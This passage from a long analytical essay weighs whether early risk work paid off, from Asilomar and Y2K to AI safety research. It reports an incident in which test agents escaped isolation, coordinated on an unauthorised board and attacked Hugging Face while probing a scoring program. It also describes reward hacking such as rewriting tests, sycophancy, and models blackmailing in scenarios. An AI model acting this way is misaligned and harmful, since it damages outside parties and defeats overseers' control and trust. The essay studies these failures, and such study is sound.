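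The scientists' caution delayed some promising experiments by about seven months, and was followed by years of rules that proved stricter than necessary. But it also improved laboratory safety at a time when the field was attracting researchers with no training in handling microbes, whose habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Berg thinks the scientists' openness also won them public trust.

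Some drawbacks were less visible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thought that worry about engineered bioweapons had probably distracted people from natural ones, which he considered more effective. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson complains that the fears persisted after the evidence had stopped supporting them. More than four decades after the moratorium ended, activists and some ethicists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown and potentially disastrous effects.

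Grace chose Asilomar to test whether the features that make AI risk work look unpromising also appear in past successes. The risk was fairly novel and hard to reason about or learn about by trial and error. But the scientists were dealing with experiments they were about to do. Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence about work that begins decades in advance.

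### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. On 1 January 2000 many programs would read "00" as 1900, and might then miscalculate interest, reject valid bank cards or shut down equipment. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published a warning in 1971, but hardly anyone acted on it. Companies and governments did most of the repair work in the second half of the 1990s, when they searched through old software and replaced or rewrote it. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at 300 billion dollars or more.

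Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A US Senate committee concluded that the Y2K repairs had averted a crisis. Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed, because countries and small businesses that had prepared much less didn't suffer noticeably more than those that had spent heavily.

This comparison is better evidence than the other cases offer, but it isn't decisive. Countries that started late depended less on computers, and they could install software that American and British engineers had already corrected. Some of the faults were also real. In England, a computer that miscalculated mothers' ages caused more than 150 pregnant women to receive wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. The most plausible conclusion is that fixing banks' and governments' main systems was necessary, while much of the last-minute checking of lifts, pumps and small firms' computers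 was not. A donor deciding whether to add money to a field needs to know how useful the last portion of the work was, and the calm of 1 January is weak evidence about that.

Bemer's warning complicates both sides of the argument about timing. He foresaw the problem with two-digit years almost thirty years ahead, when four-digit years would have been cheapest to introduce, so long-range foresight was possible. But his warning did almost no good, because those who would have had to pay for the extra memory were not those who would face the consequences.

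### Asteroids

Scientists proposed in 1980 that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998, NASA set out to find within ten years at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. It reached the target a little late, around 2011, and for most of that time it spent only a few million dollars a year on the search.

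The search for dangerous asteroids has found none on course to hit Earth in the next century. Its benefit was knowledge, since it didn't change any asteroid's path. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hitting Earth is about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only about 1 in 120,000 in the next one, because astronomers have found and tracked nearly all asteroids of that size. If one had been on course to hit Earth, people would probably have had decades to respond. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit around a larger one.

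Few people dispute that searching for asteroids was worthwhile, but deflecting them is more controversial. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and that misuse might be the greater risk. The search is also behind schedule. Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers have found fewer than half.

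The search for dangerous asteroids had advantages that AI risk work lacks. Craters show how often impacts happen, orbits are predictable, and astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed.

### Nanotechnology and the cost of speculation

The most developed argument that early work on a technology's dangers wastes resources is about nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. Around 2000, enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to bring molecular factories, much longer lives and direct links between minds and machines. In 2003 a widely cited article warned that ethics was lagging behind the science. By 2009 nanotechnology ethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports.

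Nordmann (2007) objected in *If and Then* that much of this writing begins with "if this technology were possible" and ends with "then we must act now", quietly dropping the "if" along the way. His clearest example was life extension. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. It is quite different to say that anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing is complicit in murder now, because that claim demands action while leaving out the improbable condition on which it depends.

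Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, described several ways writers get rid of the "if". One is to extend a trend. Paralysed patients using brain implants could spell out 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, so participants in one workshop suggested that such devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling words through concentration was not the start of any trend towards transmitting thoughts. Both the forecast and his reply have held up fairly well. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let patients communicate at 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation, but the devices decoded attempts to speak, not thoughts.

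Writers can also reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann's example was Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that it was a big assumption to picture 2050 without human-level AI, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann took this to mean that an idea deserved attention merely because nobody could rule it out, and he compared it to creationists asking for equal treatment because biologists lack absolute proof. He is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make two outcomes equally likely. But many forecasters now expect human-level AI within Bostrom's 50 years, so a rule against considering it would have led ethicists in 2007 to ignore a possibility that deserved attention.

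Nordmann cared about the mistake mainly because he saw ethical concern as "a scarce resource". He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. He also doubted that people today can judge a future whose inhabitants would have quite different bodies and values. He wanted ethicists to examine existing technologies and the promises scientists were using to win funding. His examples included deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and networks of radio tags that track objects and people.

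The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would deprive scientists of ethical guidance just when they were choosing what to develop, and would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she adds that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them brings the greatest net benefit. Roache thought ethicists should focus on where their efforts would do the most good, which can't be determined just from how speculative a topic is.

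This reply keeps the premise that attention is scarce and turns Nordmann's complaint into a comparison of expected value, like the one advocates of AI risk work use. It refutes any general rule against speculation, but it doesn't show that mind-reading implants deserved more attention in 2008 than the implants surgeons were already using.

In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argued that debating mind-reading takes up time ethicists could spend studying how deep-brain stimulation affects patients' moods and personalities, or how remote monitoring will change relations between patients and doctors. They said other writers had overlooked this tradeoff when claiming that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. They also noticed that nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were often the first to call for ethical debate about it, because the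 debate made their predictions seem more credible.

Nordmann and Rip gave examples of neglected topics, but they didn't measure how much work speculation had displaced. Some of the philosophers drawn to speculation might otherwise have written about something equally remote from medicine. Problems that already exist can also turn out to be small, and one of Nordmann and Rip's examples now seems less serious. According to Hansson, by 2020 undesired psychological changes seemed to be rare in existing uses of deep-brain stimulation, though he still thought concern was warranted when surgeons stimulated new parts of the brain.

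Hansson also made the more general criticism that much speculative ethics relies on what he calls a *mere possibility argument*, which holds that nobody should take an action because it could lead to disaster. Such an argument is sometimes enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory is about to put a new pistol to his head and pull the trigger for fun, "it may be loaded" is a good reason to stop him. But people can invent such an argument against almost anything, and often an equally good one in its favor. It is possible that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism in some child, and just as possible that it protects some child from autism. When only one side has passionate advocates, the public hears only about the possibilities that support that side.

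Hansson recommended checking whether there is a plausible mechanism and whether the evidence fits it. Roache had cited the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Hansson replied that particles from space with at least as much energy hit the planet all the time without destroying it. In 1969 some scientists worried that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all other water into more of itself, but chemists soon showed that it didn't exist. Both scares ended because someone did a little work on them, so Hansson's method requires some people to study far-fetched dangers, though it counts against building a large field around the first alarming idea.

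More recent writers have mostly tried to distinguish kinds of speculation. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies, but classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that examples of idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may unduly restrict speculative work. On these views, someone could reasonably study an idealised, perfectly rational AI to understand goals and power, but would need to know much more about real systems before advising a government.

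### What the record can show

There are few examples of either success or failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI development in which scientists or companies had restrained themselves with little help from government, including Szilard's secrecy and Asilomar. People remember these episodes because they involved famous scientists or were unusually dramatic. Nobody has a list of every time someone worked early on a danger, so nobody can calculate how often such work helps.

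Even when a case is well documented, it can be hard to tell whether early work paid off. Nothing goes wrong if a precaution works perfectly or if it was never needed, which is why people still disagree about whether the work to fix the year 2000 computer bug was necessary. Ord (2022) advised readers to treat the history of the atomic bomb as an account of a case similar to AI, not as an exact guide.

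Some sceptics claim that nobody has ever made a technology safe before building it. This may be true, but people have seldom tried, so the lack of successes is weak evidence that an attempt would fail.

| Case | How well people understood the danger | Time in hand | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | The physics was largely right | 6 to 11 years | Leading physicists in several countries |
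| Recombinant DNA | Largely guesswork | Months | One small field with few funders |
| Year 2000 | Exactly, down to the line of code | Nearly 30 years, but most work came in the last five | Each owner of old software |
| Asteroids | Very well | Unknown | A few observatories and one main funder |
| Nanotechnology | The feared devices did not exist | Decades | Nobody in particular |

Early work paid off most clearly where people could describe the mechanism precisely enough to know when they had finished. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds a similar pattern in pollution control. Regulators have coped fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. Newly discovered kinds of harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by refrigerants, have also come under control, but more slowly and with more conflict. The article lists AI among the hardest technologies to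 manage because a single name covers many activities with different risks. That is a reason to prefer work on a specific failure, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, over work on "AI risk" in general.

A short lead time also helped, as Ord's idea of nearsightedness would suggest. It let scientists at Asilomar discuss particular experiments and engineers in the late 1990s test the actual programs. None of the five cases is a clear success for work done mainly fifteen or more years before the danger was expected.

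The Center on Long-Term Risk found that scientists and companies are more likely to restrain themselves when their field is small, the risk is easy to see, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support restraint, and governments look ready to step in. Asilomar had most of these advantages. The year 2000 repairs involved a vast number of organisations with no central authority, but they could succeed because each organisation protected itself by fixing its own software, whatever others did. Szilard's plan needed every important physicist to stay silent, so it failed when one refused. AI risk work includes both kinds of project. A company can improve how it monitors its own models without anyone else's consent, but a plan to keep a dangerous technique secret can fail as soon as one capable laboratory publishes it.

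## Did early AI safety work turn out to be misdirected?

Before about 2020, a few people tried to make advanced AI safe without knowing how anyone would build it. Companies then built large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then receive further training from human feedback and practice tasks. We can now ask whether each early line of work was relevant to these systems (A in the formula for the value of a piece of work) and whether somebody would have done it anyway (C).

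The two tests tend to conflict. Companies have a reason to pay for research that improves their products, so research that no company would pay for may have little to do with anything they make.

### The mathematics of ideal agents

From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly on *agent foundations*, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Its researchers thought that developers without such a theory would make design mistakes they couldn't see, and that even small mistakes in a very powerful system could be disastrous. They divided the problem into building agents that reliably pursue some goal, making them tolerant of human error, and giving them the right goals. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, building reliable agents offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. That made it a convenient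 place to start, but didn't ensure that the work was relevant to AI risk.

One such question was how to reason about mathematics that nobody has had time to work out. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows, so anyone who can define pi should already be certain of its trillionth digit. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a more realistic standard called *logical induction*. It is defined using an imaginary market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and these are its probabilities. It meets the standard if no trader who uses a fast method of calculation, and risks only a limited sum, can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can do this. They also proved that such a program ends up with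 sensible probabilities, such as about 10% for each possible value of a digit that no fast method can predict, but the program is far too slow to be useful.

Other researchers at MIRI and their collaborators proved that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally gain by betraying the other. They also tried to design an agent that would neither resist shutdown nor seek it, and found flaws in their own proposals.

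In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of this research for others to criticise. He thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this estimate to 10% because he expected other research to make much of the theory unnecessary.

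Dewey couldn't find any case where researchers had used a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review papers from the programme, and their reviews suggested that the programme had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other technical research. Dewey acknowledged that MIRI's unusual style might have put researchers off. He thought its decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up.

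Nate Soares replied that small early decisions can do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose a way to mark the end of a piece of text that still causes security holes. The example shows he is right about early choices, but programmers already knew of a safer way to store text and didn't need a general theory of computation to find it.

Agent foundations did well on the second test. Dewey thought other researchers and funders were unlikely to take it up, so he wanted it to continue at about its existing size, despite his 10% estimate. A reply to *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar defence, that MIRI was exploring a combination of assumptions that no other group shared. That is a good argument for supporting a small amount of such work, which was not necessarily a mistake even if the work failed.

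Early work on the theory of rational choice has mostly not proved useful so far. Nobody builds a language model by writing down such a theory, and the theorems have had little visible influence on how companies train or test one. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a separate, engineering-heavy programme, but in 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) puts policy and communications ahead of research, because MIRI had come to think that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time without a halt to AI development. Later that year MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, including Abram Demski, who described losing his job in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024).

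People close to MIRI disagree about how to judge the effort. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. He thought the later research push had also been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. A critic in the same discussion complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had long doubted neural networks, yet reached the same conclusions after they succeeded. The employee answered that the kind of AI had never mattered to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to aim at human flourishing. His answer may support the argument that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't justify the research programme, because design principles for a reasoner are useful only if someone designs one, and companies train theirs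 instead.

A commenter on the strategy update thought MIRI had given up too soon. By her estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Some former members of the team still pursue the theory, but according to a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a network set up for them received little funding. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) was supporting only a small amount of alignment research of its own. Researchers still work on some of the problems MIRI named, even though work on its mathematical approach has declined. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists six research agendas that address a system's incentive to resist shutdown or correction, and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

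### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In 2016 six researchers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote for people who worked on machine learning and described accidents that could happen with fairly ordinary systems, using a cleaning robot as their running example. The last column below gives a comparable accident for an AI agent of the kind companies sell today.

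| Problem | Cleaning robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Deletes files its user needed while tidying a folder |
| Reward hacking | Covers a mess so that it can't see it | Rewrites the tests its code is supposed to pass |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner can't check every room | Reviewers can't read everything it writes |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Tries out commands on a live database |
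| Change of setting | Learns in an office, then works in a factory | Meets a request unlike any in its training |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems that all apply to current systems, but the research that followed has been less relevant to them. Much of the early work on side effects and safe exploration used tiny simulated worlds, where an agent had to learn from scratch not to break things. Training text already teaches language models that vases are fragile, so developers instead have to get the models to act on that information. Reward hacking and scalable oversight have stayed much more relevant, and both are now large areas of research.

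The second test is harder to apply. Engineers had studied changes of setting for years, because a self-driving car has to work in bad weather as well as sunshine. Anyone who trains a system to maximise a score also eventually runs into reward hacking. Late in 2016, OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players. The paper probably gave such problems a name and made them a respectable topic in machine learning earlier than would otherwise have happened, though nobody has measured how much earlier.

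### Learning from human preferences

The following year, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system when nobody can write down the goal. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that the scores predict the person's choices:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 = e^(r₁) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

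If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. The system then practises whatever earns a high score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

No other early safety work has influenced real products as much as training models on human preferences. In 2022 OpenAI applied this method to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach, and companies still use it in 2026, often alongside written rules.

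Dewey anticipated this in 2017, when he thought it about 75% likely that learning from people would prove more promising than agent foundations. But he hoped developers would train systems to *reason* in ways people approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to pass through steps that people endorsed. Companies now also train models on tasks that a computer marks automatically. This can reward a correct final answer whatever reasoning produced it, which removes much of the protection he had in mind.

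The method also rewards behavior that looks good to a judge, even when it isn't good. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users too much, and the company partly blamed a new training signal based on user ratings.

Preference learning is also the line of work that companies would most obviously have developed on their own. Academics had already trained simple agents on human feedback for about a decade, and a chatbot that does what people want is easier to sell. Safety researchers probably sped up the method's development by an unknown amount, and people still dispute whether that did more good than harm.

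### Interpretability

Olah and his colleagues wanted to find out what happens inside a neural network. By 2020 they had identified small circuits in networks that classify images, such as one that combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars. They hoped that researchers could eventually analyze a whole network this way and check whether it was safe.

Language models turned out to be harder to interpret, because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers responded with *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that split a model's internal activity into many more features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

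Some leading interpretability researchers lowered their hopes for the field in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. The autoencoders did worse on unfamiliar examples than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that draws one dividing line through the model's internal activity. The team made autoencoders a lower priority, and its leader, Neel Nanda, concluded that interpretability alone was unlikely to catch a deceptive AI reliably. In the newer approach, which the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls "pragmatic interpretability", researchers apply probes and similar light tools to particular safety problems and no longer try to reverse-engineer the whole network. Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, was more hopeful and wanted interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

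A test from the same year partly supports both views. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But one of the successful teams found the objective by searching the training data, without using sparse autoencoders. So the tools helped, but the test doesn't show that they were necessary. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

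This research plainly bears on current systems, though it has delivered much less than its founders hoped.

### Predictions that came true

The early researchers seem to have been better at forecasting problems than at engineering solutions. The clearest example is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

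METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. Either way, they were putting effort into the scoring when they were supposed to be doing the task. *Concrete Problems* had described this kind of behavior ten years earlier, using the example of a robot that covers up a mess. MIRI's researchers had also argued for years that a capable system could easily escape an isolated environment, when some people thought isolation would be enough.

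The match is imperfect because *Concrete Problems* was mostly about single systems, and hundreds of agents helping one another is a different and harder problem. METR also did not report that the agents were trying to gain lasting power, which the most frightening predictions require. The agents were hacking because OpenAI had set them a hacking test, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary jobs. But it does show that a failure researchers had identified in toy examples can recur in a very capable system and harm an outside company.

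The attack also shows that correctly predicting a problem does little to prevent it. It happened even though everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI presumably knew about reward hacking.

### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

In August 2015, Vox journalist Dylan Matthews reported on an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in California. The organisers opened by telling the audience that they were all trying to save the world, according to the extract in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews had expected to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He feared that a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals was becoming preoccupied with speculation about a technology that didn't exist.

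He also objected to how people defended the work. Passages in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) show that he kept hearing that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk outweighs global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. He replied that the same logic could justify almost anything. Scott Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that a probability that small is hard to justify, even though anyone can write one down.

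In 2026 Matthews wrote that he had been extremely obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, leading computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had supposed. Three people he met at the conference went on to do influential work. Olah more or less founded the study of neural networks' inner mechanisms, Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Matthews said he now trusts this community's predictions much more.

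Jeff Kaufman, who spoke at the same conference, also had second thoughts. He had argued there that building the movement should come first, and that global poverty was the best choice for directly useful work alongside it. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he wrote that he was unhappy with how his talk had treated existential risk.

Matthews's change of mind is good evidence that dismissing AI in 2015 was a mistake, but weaker evidence that the community is generally good at forecasting. He remembers the people who became prominent and admits he has forgotten some of the others. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. He now works for Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI risk work, though a writer still has something to lose by publicly retracting a well-known article.

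The most important reply came from a reader who had made the same mistake, thinking AI was a "nothingburger", and now accepted that the safety community had been right about its progress. But he saw no strong evidence that the community had reduced the risk. Films had made the idea of dangerous AI familiar long before, and he thought governments and companies might have reacted to recent progress in much the same way without a safety movement. In terms of the formula, Matthews had changed his mind about P, the chance that the problem is real, while the reader was asking about R, the share of the risk removed, and C, the chance that nobody else would have removed it.

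Defenders cited better-staffed government institutes, independent testers such as METR, training programmes for researchers, and Redwood's work on *AI control*, which aims to keep people safe even from a model with bad goals. Another participant noted that these are all steps towards reducing risk, and the reader had doubted that such steps end up reducing it. One defender answered that AI has not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This is fair, but it also means that nobody can yet claim that the work has succeeded.

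### Would companies have done it anyway?

The sceptical reader mainly argued that AI companies would have studied interpretability and control for commercial reasons, since no customer wants a product that misbehaves or that nobody understands. Another participant tried to check this by counting recent citations of interpretability papers. He found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else. If ordinary commercial motives explained the research, we would expect it to be spread more evenly among companies that sell similar products. But he had relied on a quick search and warned that people could dispute his criteria. A company with the same motives may also neglect the research because it can read its rivals' papers for free.

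In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined more systematically whether progress on safety benchmarks was anything more than general progress in AI. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used the one factor that best explained the differences to give each model a single capability score. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

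"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. More capable models were better at avoiding common misconceptions and at recognising what most people consider immoral, so a company could improve these scores just by building a stronger model. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. Other measures, including some tests of social bias, had little connection with capability, and a few got worse as capability rose. For instance, stronger models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

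If a safety score rises whenever a model gets more capable, companies will raise it anyway, and someone who works on it full time has little counterfactual impact. Effort is more likely to make a difference where capability doesn't help, or where it hurts. This rule is useful for choosing projects, but the correlation can mislead. Companies that can afford to train the strongest models can also afford the most safety training, so part of the correlation may come from safety training rather than capability.

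A follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's behaviour and decides which are unsafe. The table shows the rank correlation between three ways of scoring R-Judge and two tests of knowledge. A value of +1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

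| R-Judge score | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Share of safe records that the model recognises as safe | +0.16 | +0.07 |

So the same answers can look like a product of general capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on how researchers score them. A worse fault of the official score is that a program that calls every record unsafe would get 0.69, beating five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

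Wang and colleagues also found that no single benchmark could replace the others. The smallest Llama model scored best of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. A weak model may look safe on AgentHarm partly because it can't finish the task. The researchers warn against reading too much into small samples. With seven models, doing well on one test seemed to go with doing badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 the pattern vanished (+0.02).

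In one of their checks, more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. The *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs of the same pattern in several other benchmarks, where stronger models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) provides some evidence that deliberate work helps, reporting that training agents specifically for safety made them much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would have predicted.

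The claim that companies would have done the work anyway is strongest for preference learning, which makes a product better for the person paying for it. It is much weaker for failures that are rare, hard to see or mainly harmful to someone else. An AI company has less reason to prevent an attack on a stranger than a rude reply to a customer. It may still act after the first public incident. In that case, earlier research makes the remedy available sooner than the company would have found it, and the value of that depends on how much damage would have happened in between.

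## Will AI systems soon do this research better than people can now?

Even if no company would pay a person to do a piece of safety research, an AI system might do it a few years later for much less money. Today's research would then be largely redundant, which lowers C, the chance that nobody else would have done the work.

AI companies are trying to automate AI research, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that if current trends continue until AI systems contribute as much research effort as people do, AI research effort would then multiply by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. This is because running a model of a given ability gets about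 ten times cheaper each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models as the year before.

Suppose AI systems come to do as much safety research as 1,000 people, roughly the size of today's field. If their effort then grows 25-fold in a year, they will do about 7,500 researcher-years of work in that year, which would take the 1,000 people about seven and a half years. Most of what people discover before this surge would have been discovered only a little later without them. On this argument, people who worry about AI should either prepare for the surge or work on something else.

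Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), agrees that automation matters most but draws a different conclusion. He used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to build an aligned superintelligence, and now thinks that was the wrong question. He argues that it should be no harder to build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts, and that this AI could then help with the remaining work. He also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do such research, so there will probably be a period when somebody could use AI for it. In a companion essay, *AI for AI safety*, he calls this the most important use of AI for making AI safe. But he thinks it could fail in many ways, and wants people to work extremely hard to make it succeed.

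### Ten faults and 28 researchers

The strongest evidence that AI can already do some safety research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. An agent read a survey of the published research and the other agents' results, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

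A method's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a method that raised the rate at which a model avoids a fault from 60% to 80% would score 50%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of their scores, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

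The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also beat the original model on a test they had never seen. The methods chosen for follow-up worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours, at $150 an hour. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost about $960 in model fees for a full 48 hours (about $4 an hour each), not counting the chips, while one researcher cost up to $1,200.

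Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents learned from every result. The AI score is also the best of about 150, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods received scores with random error, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have had better ideas than these 28.

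The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one approach, built on a technique that human researchers had published in 2023. When the agents had no survey of published research, their score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though that compares only one run of each kind. People had also created most of the tests. The earlier research was therefore useful, but a further human idea added little. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

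In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Anthropic reported all of these figures about its own systems, and they cover only the ten faults.

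### Two papers that the experts rejected

An agent that gets a score after every attempt has an easier job than a researcher who must decide what is worth measuring. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the harder job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's main study. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. Some of the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's paper.

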